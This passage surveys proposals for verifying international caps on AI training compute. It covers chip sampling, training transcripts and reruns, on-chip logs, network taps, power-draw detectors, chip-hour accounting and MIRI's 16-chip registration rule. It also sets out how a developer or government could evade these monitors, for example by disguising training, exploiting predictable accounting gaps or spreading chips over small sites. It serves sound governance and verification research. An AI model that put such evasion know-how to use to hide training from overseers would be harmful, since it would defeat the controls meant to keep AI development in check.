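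The developer would also keep a transcript of every training run, containing the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and copies of the weights saved during training. When an inspector found a hash of a model's weights on a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to weights with the same hash. Training is nearly deterministic, so a false transcript should produce different weights. The verifier could then use the number of parameters and training tokens in the true transcript to calculate the run's compute.

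Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Snapshots saved before a run passes the cap do not show a violation, since the developer could lawfully have stopped there, so Shavit calculates the chance of catching a run that reaches twice the cap. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, the cap is 10^26 FLOP, and the half of the run above the cap takes a year. Under his formula, inspectors would need to examine about 75 randomly chosen chips during that year to have a 90 percent chance of finding a snapshot that shows a violation. With a cap of 10^25, the number rises to about 760. Both figures assume that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. For a worldwide system with ten million chips and a threshold of 10^25, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year, which would require about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects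 nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Those numbers hold only if the verifier can tell a true transcript from a forged one, which Shavit left as an open problem. An earlier method, proof of learning, reruns short segments of training and compares the results with the developer's saved copies, but other researchers found ways to fool it. Shavit's verifier faces a harder opponent, who knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computation on a forgery than on the run. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit saw no straightforward way for a chip to detect when to save snapshots. Until somebody found one, owners would have to keep some chips outside the system, and the verifier could verify only the rest.

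### The accounts, step by step

Later schemes keep the transcripts and reruns, and add checks that don't depend on the chip's own software. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three rely on equipment (logs on the chips, taps on the network and electrical sensors) and three on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes many of the same methods and also considers letting inspectors read the developer's code. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues includes inspectors, checks on and off the chip, and cryptographic proofs of training, but not reruns.

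The schemes differ in detail, but the accounting would go roughly as follows.

1. The owner declares every AI chip. Inspectors count the chips, and cameras show whether anyone moves or opens them.
2. The owner declares each job the chips did, with its code, data and results. To protect secrets, the owner can hand over hashes first and the material itself only later, under controlled conditions.
3. The chips, or instruments attached to them, record samples of what actually happened.
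4. The verifier picks random pieces of the declared work and reruns them on equipment that both sides trust.
5. The verifier adds up the work it has confirmed and compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time.

The declared work includes answering customers, which the verifier can check by rerunning a random selection of their questions.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a regime to prevent violations at monitored sites, because the owner would have to switch off any chips whose use remained in doubt. Shutting them down would stop secret training, but it would also stop lawful work, which a cap is meant to permit.

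The checks in steps 3 and 4 record different things and require trust in different equipment.

| Check | What it records | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Logs on the chip | Code, weights and data in the chip's memory | The chip's design, manufacture and software |
| Network taps | Data passing between machines, or in and out of the building | The taps, and the absence of other connections |
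| Electrical sensors | The current or power a chip draws | The sensors, and recordings of known work for comparison |
| Reruns | Whether the declared work gives the declared result | The equipment for the rerun, and the tests for forgery |

### Logs and taps

Logs on the chip give the closest view of a computation, because the chip handles the code and data directly. Some AI chips already have some of the necessary features. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved software, and "confidential computing" runs a program in a protected area that even the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read. In a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute used this technology to run confidential safety tests.

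Logging a whole training run is much harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reported in 2024 that Nvidia's confidential computing worked with only one H100 at a time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the limitation but cites an older source, so newer equipment may have overcome it. Baker and colleagues also doubt that existing chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security features. Replacing four million H100s because of an unpatchable hardware flaw would cost about $120 billion. Baker and colleagues outline a system in which chips sign a certificate for every job and the owner cannot secretly delete certificates, but only a limited form of it existed when they wrote in 2025.

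A network tap copies the data passing between machines, so the verifier does not have to trust the chip. Tapping the connections between individual chips would mean redesigning some of the data centre's fastest and most closely guarded hardware. Connections between servers are easier to reach, but at 100 gigabytes a second a single tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample. According to Baker and colleagues, how to confirm from such records that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

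*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping only the links between a data centre and the outside world. The tap would hash all the traffic, and a separate secure cluster could later replay the declared work to check that the inputs and outputs match. This would make it hard to get the results of a secret run out of the building, but the paper acknowledges that the tap would not directly prevent the run.

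### What a chip's current reveals

Three experiments from 2026 tested whether a chip's physical behaviour reveals training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. In 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. It caught training only 43 percent of the time when faced with the most difficult disguise, which it had not seen before. The method also works only if the owner cannot alter the readings, and preventing that would require extra security in the chip.

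Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that assumption by clamping their own probe around the power supply of one H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 models and 25 other programs. Their detector separated training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training stood out mainly when the chip updated the model's weights.

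The researchers then disguised training in four ways and tested each one on a detector trained only on the other three. The detector caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth it caught 48 to 88 percent, which rose to at least 98 percent when they added a rule for detecting the weight update. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a cheat would need more chips or more time.

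Tom Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a monitor that learns the pattern of permitted work from recordings and flags anything unlike it, so it needs no examples of cheating. On one H200 GPU, it detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Its reliability depended on the recordings. When they lacked a permitted workload, the alarm stayed on almost the whole time that workload ran, which made the fault obvious. When training had contaminated the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Testing the monitor with known training exposes some of these failures.

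The last two experiments used a single chip, and a large site would multiply the errors. At Kimpson's rate, which is very rough because it rests on a single false alarm, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, too many to investigate. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising one together, as they would during a large run, but an innocent software change across the site might have the same effect. MIRI's *Summary* warns that indirect methods like this are difficult to make robust against a determined cheat.

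In nuclear monitoring terms, these experiments solve identification but not estimation. They show that a chip was training, but a cap permits training up to a limit. Ten thousand chips could be training in one illegal run or ten lawful ones, and each chip's current might look the same either way.

### Rerunning a sample

Reruns test whether the developer's declarations are accurate. They also show how much training a declared run involved, because the developer has to supply everything needed to repeat it.

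A verifier can detect a secret run by rerunning a small sample of the declared work. Suppose a developer has disguised the run as other work, so that 8 percent of the declared pieces are false. If all the pieces are the same size and a rerun always exposes a false one, rerunning 36 pieces chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false piece. If only 0.8 percent are false, the verifier needs to rerun 373 for the same chance.

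A rerun may not always expose a false piece, partly because honest reruns may not match exactly either. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the operations, which can vary between runs. The verifier therefore has to accept an approximate match without leaving room for a forgery. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on equipment that gives the same result every time, and Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible for inference. For training, they list tests that could expose forgeries, such as requiring random starting weights and checking whether a model has memorised its most recent training data. Experiments support some of these tests, but Baker and colleagues call the experiments limited and say that new attacks remain possible, though these would face many constraints.

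*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the method to fine-tuning and inference, for customers who pay another company to run a model. Its system, AFTUNE, first uses hashes to check that nobody has altered the stored records. It then recomputes chosen steps and layers inside a protected area of the hardware, with each recomputation small enough to fit there. This is enough for a customer who wants to know whether a job was done honestly, but the verifier of a cap also has to know whether the company ran any other jobs.

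### Balancing the hours

To find undeclared work, the verifier has to compare the confirmed total with what the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues set out several ways to do this, of which the simplest is to count hours. Electricity meters show when the chips were active, and the verifier calculates how many of those hours the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

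In practice, utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. Take again a site of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, that performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year at 40 percent of that peak. The work takes 876 million chip-hours, and the developer declares all of it. If the verifier assumes that a competent developer would reach 50 percent, the declared operations account for only 701 million of those hours. The other 175 million, a fifth of the total, would be enough for three secret runs of 10^26 operations each.

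The opposite mistake, assuming too low a figure, is worse. If the verifier assumes 40 percent and the developer reaches 50, the developer can carry out those three secret runs and still present accounts that balance. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend a high estimate. They also suggest giving developers technical help to run their chips more efficiently, so that honest ones don't fail the test.

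Another method estimates operations from the energy the chips use. The verifier has to know how many operations a chip performs per unit of energy, which varies with the type of work and the chip's temperature and speed. It also has to allow for calculations that chips repeat to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer who declares a run of 10^25 operations although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the verifier accepts repetition as the explanation for the difference, a developer who repeated less than it claimed could use the remaining operations for other work. A treaty could limit how much repetition a developer may claim, or forbid repetition, but forbidding it would make training less efficient.

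The verifier can also compare each chip's power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. Kimpson tested a similar method. The comparison complements the count of hours, because a developer who found a more efficient way to run its chips would probably change the pattern too.

### How much may stay unexplained

A rough calculation, not taken from any of these proposals, shows how accurate the accounts would have to be. It uses the same site, which can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year.

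| Cap per run | Share of the site's yearly computation |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.08 percent |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.8 percent |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 percent |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80 percent |

If the unexplained share of a site's computation is smaller than the figure in the table, it cannot contain a secret run as large as the cap. A site with a million chips would perform ten times as much computation, so verifying a cap of 10^26 there would require accounting for all but 0.8 percent of it.

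The factor of 1.3 that American officials accepted for yields would be far too loose here, except for the highest cap. Applied to the site's yearly total, it gives a range from about 1.0 to 1.6 × 10^27 operations, and the top of that range leaves room for three undeclared runs of 10^26. A cap of 10^26 would need a factor of about 1.08, and a cap of 10^25 about 1.008. The standard is stricter than for yields because a seismologist measures each explosion separately, so the error is proportional to that explosion, while someone accounting for computation has to find a secret run by subtracting one much larger number from another, and the error in either number can be bigger than the run itself.

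Even these figures are too generous if a developer adds secret training to a lawful model. Suppose the cap is 10^26 and the developer has declared a run of 9 × 10^25. Another 2 × 10^25 operations on the same weights would break the cap and use only 1.6 percent of the site's annual capacity. MIRI's draft treaty deals with this by limiting further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations, but the whole site could perform that many in about 42 minutes.

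Baker and colleagues acknowledge that methods that observe a chip from outside are imprecise, and consider them most suitable where missing a small fraction of the computation would not matter much. Logs on the chip could eventually be more precise, if they can be made secure.

### Gaps that a cheat can foresee

An error in the accounts helps a developer cheat only if the developer can predict it. Suppose each month's account is uncertain by 8 percent, in an unpredictable direction. A developer who relied on that margin would have enough room for secret work in some months and too little in others. If the monthly errors are independent, they also partly cancel over a year, leaving the yearly total uncertain by only about 2.3 percent. But if the verifier's method always misses 8 percent of the computation, the developer can use that share every month and complete a run of 10^26 operations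 by the end of the year.

The Soviet Union could only guess how the Americans converted magnitudes into yields, because the constants were secret. An AI developer would be in a better position, because it knows how efficiently its own chips run. It would probably know what efficiency the verifier assumes too, since honest developers would want to be sure beforehand that their accounts would balance. The verifier can keep other parts of the method secret, such as which pieces of work it will rerun. Shavit suggests that verifiers build private collections of tests for forged transcripts, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency does not disclose all its methods.

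Using several checks makes it harder for a cheat to foresee a gap. If reruns and electrical sensors would each miss a certain violation half the time, and they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in four. But if both relied on the same false count of chips, the second check would add nothing. A strong check on one kind of cheating also cannot make up for a weak check on another. Reruns, for example, cannot detect work that nobody declared, however well they check declared work. As Baker and colleagues point out, a rational cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely.

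The people who work on a secret run are also a useful check, because a developer that fools the instruments must still keep its staff from talking. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and fewer people will need to know about it as AI does more of the engineering.

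### Keeping the developer's secrets

For CORRTEX, the host had to let foreigners examine the outside of the canister that held the bomb. Verifying a training run by repeating it requires access equivalent to seeing the bomb's design, because the verifier has to run the developer's code on the developer's data and compare the resulting weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that in some futures this information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

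The usual proposal is a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers with no connection to the internet. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and operates the machines so it can trust the results. The developer supervises their use and controls what leaves the building, so the verifier learns little more than whether the work passed. In Shavit's version, the developer first hands over hashes of the data, then brings the data itself only into the cluster, where both sides can confirm that it matches the hashes.

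The difficulty is finding computers that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". If the verifier uses its own type of chip, the developer has to convert its programs, and small differences in the results become harder to interpret. If the verifier uses the developer's type, it may be relying on a manufacturer in the country it is inspecting.

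Customers also need their data kept confidential. Rerunning a sample of their questions requires storing them, but some AI companies promise certain customers that they will store nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for only a few days, letting large customers keep their own records, or storing only a random sample that the verifier chooses from hashes of the data. They expect the storage itself to add about 0.01 percent to the cost of inference.

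Electrical sensors seem less intrusive, but they can also reveal too much, as the CORRTEX cable did when it picked up the pulse that could reveal a bomb's design. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals. Their own detector worked almost as well on recordings that kept only one measurement in 256, so an agreement might permit a slower sensor that, like the CORRTEX recorder, captures less.

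*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes a method that needs no access to code. Inspectors would check that the chips were wired into small groups, of 128 for example, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Answering text questions needs little communication between groups, but a large training run needs a lot. A group of 128 H100s running at peak 8-bit speed performs only about 8 × 10^24 operations in a year, so one group alone would need more than a year to exceed a cap of 10^25. The 2024 paper estimated that these limits on connections could be ready in less than a year, compared with one to five years for reruns. However, the limits might rule out some lawful work with images and video, and they would fail if developers learned to train large models efficiently over slow connections.

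## Rules that detection alone could check

An inspector can check how chips are wired together without knowing what they computed. Treaty negotiators can apply the same idea to other rules by restricting things that are easy to see. They did this in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the inspections that a total ban on nuclear tests would need. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Moscow had offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which seismologists could not always tell from earthquakes.

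Some proposals for AI take a similar approach. They limit how fast a group of chips can compute, how the chips are linked, or how many chips anyone may keep without registering them.

### Limits on speed

Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that limit operations per second as well as total operations. *A Narrow Path* forbids more than 10^19 FLOP/s and requires a licence above 10^17. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both figures ten times higher. The table converts these speeds into numbers of H100 chips at peak 16-bit speed. It also shows how long a cluster of that size, running at 40 percent of peak, would need to reach 10^27 FLOP, the training cap in both proposals.

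| Speed limit | H100 chips | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | About 100 | 790 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | About 1,000 | 79 years |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | About 10,000 | 8 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | About 100,000 | 290 days |

If no cluster could exceed 10^19 FLOP/s, the cap of 10^27 FLOP would need almost no further enforcement, because reaching it would take eight years and no developer would spend that long on one training run. A 10^19 FLOP/s cluster would draw about 10 megawatts, roughly the size at which satellites begin to find data centres reliably.

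A limit on a cluster's computing speed is still a cap, so a verifier has to measure clusters near the limit. But capacity is much easier to measure than training compute, because the chips stay in place and an inspector can count them. An estimate made from outside, with an error like Epoch AI's, might put a site of 10,000 chips anywhere from 6,000 to 17,000. An inspector inside could count the chips in a few days. Making sure that two lawful clusters were not secretly working together would be harder.

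Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* applies Aguirre's limit of 10^20 to the rate of computation behind a model's outputs, not to the capacity of a building. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define that rate as the operations needed to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For one model answering steadily, this is about the speed of the cluster that runs it. But a much larger site could comply by dividing its chips among independent models. To check the rule there, a verifier would have to know which chips had contributed to each output, the kind of accounting the rule might have avoided.

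Detection could come closer to checking Aguirre's rule for smaller clusters. Any group of chips with fast links and a combined speed of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. Manufacturers could also give each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to, to limit cluster size. *Keep the Future Human* says that today's chips already have the features needed for a first version. Baker and colleagues were less confident that those features could withstand a government trying to defeat them.

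### Registration above 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft MIRI researchers published in November 2025, has a much lower limit on capacity. Anyone with more computing speed than 16 H100s in one place would have to keep the chips in a facility declared to a new international body. H100s often come in servers of eight, so two servers would be exempt, but a third in the same building would put all three under the rule. Chips in different places count as one cluster if fast connections join them or if they work on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few people would break the rule by accident.

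Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the international body certified their destruction.

Possession alone violates this rule. An inspector who finds a hundred unregistered H100s in a warehouse only has to count them and doesn't need to know what they have computed. The draft cites the 1974 test ban treaty as a precedent for numerical limits, which it says prevent disputes over the meaning of words. But the quarrel over Soviet yields shows that such limits can lead to disputes over measurement instead. A limit of 16 chips should cause fewer of these disputes than a limit of 150 kilotons, because both sides can count the chips.

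The draft sets the number at 16 chips to fit its limits on training. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the speed used in earlier examples, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second. The middle column below is a new calculation from that speed. The last column uses the draft's assumption of 8-bit numbers at half the chips' peak speed.

| Limit in the draft | Time for 16 chips | Time at the draft's speed |
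|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP: training needs approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP: cap on further training of an existing model | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP: cap on training a new model | 5 years | 2 years |

An unregistered cluster could exceed the monitoring threshold within weeks but would need years to exceed the main cap. The draft accepts this on the grounds that training at the lower level has so far produced harmless models. The cap on further training is less well protected, because someone with 16 lawful, unregistered chips could download an existing model that fits in the chips' memory and exceed that cap in a few months.

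It would also be hard to find everyone who broke the registration rule. The draft rates data centres with 100,000 chips as easy to find, those with 10,000 as probably easy, those with 1,000 as uncertain, and those with fewer than 100 as quite difficult. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no noticeable external cooling. It draws about 100 kilowatts, as do many ordinary businesses. Investigators would have to rely on sales records, interviews and informers. The draft's text allows 120 days for the whole search, but according to a table in its appendix, clusters of 16 chips are not expected to be registered until the second year.

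Seismologists have to keep watching for secret nuclear tests because a state can prepare a new one at any time, but the search for hidden AI chips might eventually end. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only a few companies can make advanced AI chips and the parts they need. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips made before the agreement. Those chips would lose much of their value, since AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years.

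### Serving users with the same chips

Registration shows where the chips are but not what they are doing. The draft would stop large training runs while letting registered chips keep running existing models to answer users' questions. Most AI chips can do both, so when an owner says its chips are only serving users, the verifier again has an identification problem and needs some way to check the claim.

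The draft also requires some estimation, though of an easier kind. It allows training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve. The developer must first give them its code, data and an estimate of the total operations. With these, inspectors could count the operations fairly accurately. The international body could also exempt uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even from the main cap. Inspectors would then have to verify the purpose of the training, and they could learn very little about that from the number of operations.

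A rule about how companies divide their computing has the same problem. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the American government could require companies to use a minimum share of their compute to serve outside customers. If the minimum were 60 percent, for example, the verifier would have to measure the share. A minimum of 100 percent would stop frontier training, because companies would have to leave idle any chips their customers didn't need. The verifier would then have to recognise any training that happened, but not measure how much. The proposal also concedes that companies could produce training data in advance and that their models would keep getting more efficient to run.

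Limits on the links between chips are meant to restrict large training runs through hardware, since those runs need fast connections. Estimates of how well this would work differ widely. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* calculates that such limits would force a cheat to use at least 350 times as many chips, or take 350 times as long, to train a model ten times the size of today's largest. The company promotes the technique it is evaluating. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, written after about a week's research, concludes that the limits might hardly slow some training, because much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model. Both estimates may be right, but for different kinds of training. If so, the value of link limits depends on how much of a future training run will be reinforcement learning, and a developer planning to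 cheat could choose the kind of training that the limits affect least.

Chips that could run models but not train them would be a more reliable answer. MIRI recommends designing some, and notes that manufacturers already sell chips specialised for running models. Those chips would probably be inefficient for large-scale training, but a determined government might still use them for it. If engineers could build chips that were unable to train large models, an inspector would only need to confirm that a building contained no other kind. Replacing the existing chips would be expensive, and someone would have to test whether the new ones could be modified for training.

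The surest method is to switch off any chips whose use remains in doubt, as the draft requires, and have inspectors check that they stay off. A shut-down data centre draws almost no power and gives off almost no heat, so any substantial activity is a violation. The verifier doesn't have to decide whether the chips are training or estimate how many operations they have performed. Among these proposals, only a shutdown or the use of chips that cannot train would make detection enough at a known site.

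MIRI's researchers also considered having governments destroy the chips and dismantle the factories that make them. A country that later broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much more time to respond. The researchers decided against this because it would have ended the useful work that existing models do. Their draft keeps those benefits but makes verification harder.

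### Many small sites

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) describes a gap in the registration rule. A cheat could spread thousands of chips over many small sites, each below the limit, and have them train one model together over the internet. The 2025 draft already prohibited this, but an inspector who found one of the sites might not be able to prove that it belonged to a network. An illegal cluster could therefore pass for a small lawful one, just as a muffled explosion could pass for a smaller, permitted one under a low cap on nuclear tests.

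MIRI used a simulation to estimate how well training would work if it were spread across many sites, and then proposed limiting a cluster's total memory as well as its speed. It estimates that adding the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a model at the scale of today's largest, and would require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit each of the tens of thousands of sites. MIRI thinks such an operation would almost certainly be discovered through the initial search for chips, an informer, or an inspection that connected one site to the others.

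At that scale the conclusion is plausible, mainly because so many people would have to keep quiet. But the simulation extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs than anyone has attempted this way, and MIRI was defending its own proposal. The argument is also weaker for smaller violations. Five sites with 16 chips each would reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in a year if they lost no efficiency by working apart. Real sites would lose some, so a cheat would need more of them, but perhaps not enough to make discovery likely.

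Violations just above the cap are therefore the hardest to find, but also the least dangerous. Supporters of a total test ban made the same argument about very small explosions. For AI, it holds only as long as a model trained with slightly more than 10^24 operations remains harmless.

### Limits that have to fall

A fixed limit on unregistered clusters may not give enough protection for long. The draft cites research showing that the operations needed to train a model of a given ability have been falling by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, it would be about five after one year, about two after the next, and less than one chip before the end of the third. The limit would eventually reach home computers. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

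Keep the Future Human acknowledges a further difficulty with a fixed limit on operations per second. As chips become faster, smaller and smaller clusters will reach the limit, and eventually perhaps a single chip will. A government could raise the limit to spare ordinary owners, but more efficient training would be a reason to lower it.

The draft would restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips so that the limits could stay where they are. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting informers. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with hundreds critical to progress. Even with so few people to monitor, research would be much harder to detect than chips, because a new idea requires no building or power supply. Inspectors can easily apply the 16-chip rule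 by counting chips, but the rule would stay useful only if governments could also enforce the ban on research.

The draft accepts that it would give up some of the benefits of better AI, risk exposing secrets, impose losses on industry and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. It argues that uncontrolled development carries greater risks of the same kind. Many owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Military and intelligence agencies may have far more than 16 chips doing work unrelated to AI. The draft allows less intrusive inspection of these agencies, which would make their buildings an attractive place to hide a training run. It also recognises that countries might resent the unequal treatment.

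Some of the owners who bore these burdens would pose no danger today. At the speed used above, 16 H100s would need almost 500 years to perform 10^26 operations. A higher limit would spare most of these owners and be easier to enforce, since larger clusters are easier to find. But it would protect less against better algorithms and small sites working together.

### Warning without a cap

A more modest agreement could leave the size of training runs unlimited and require only that governments tell each other about large ones. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, examines a case in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a stated number of operations and allow monitoring of it. That number is a reporting threshold, so a larger run would be a violation only if a government failed to declare it.

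Each side would gain time to respond to what the other was building. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap, but thinks governments that refused to stop might still accept it. They would do so only if they expected the competition to last a long time. A government that believed a small lead would give it a permanent advantage would have little reason to warn its rival.

The agreement would still require estimation, because a verifier who accused a government of not declaring a run would have to show that the run had exceeded the threshold. But the estimate could be much rougher than under a cap. An honest government unsure of its total could declare the run anyway and lose little. If negotiators set the threshold well below the size of the runs that worried them, any dangerous undeclared run would exceed it many times over. The 50-kiloton trigger for measurement in the 1990 protocol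 worked similarly.

Daley mainly worries that better monitoring could make agreement harder. To check the size of a run, monitors might want to know how many chips a laboratory has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. A rival would learn from the same facts how quickly the laboratory's country could expand its AI effort. A government that feared this would restrict access, which would leave more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country could then use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which would require still more access.

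He suggests designing the monitoring so that it reveals as little as possible beyond whether the country is complying, and so that the inspected country can check what information has left its facilities. He admits that it is conjecture whether this would work against a hostile intelligence service. The information would also have to arrive early, because if a verifier discovers an undeclared run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the other side learns of the violation without any advance warning.
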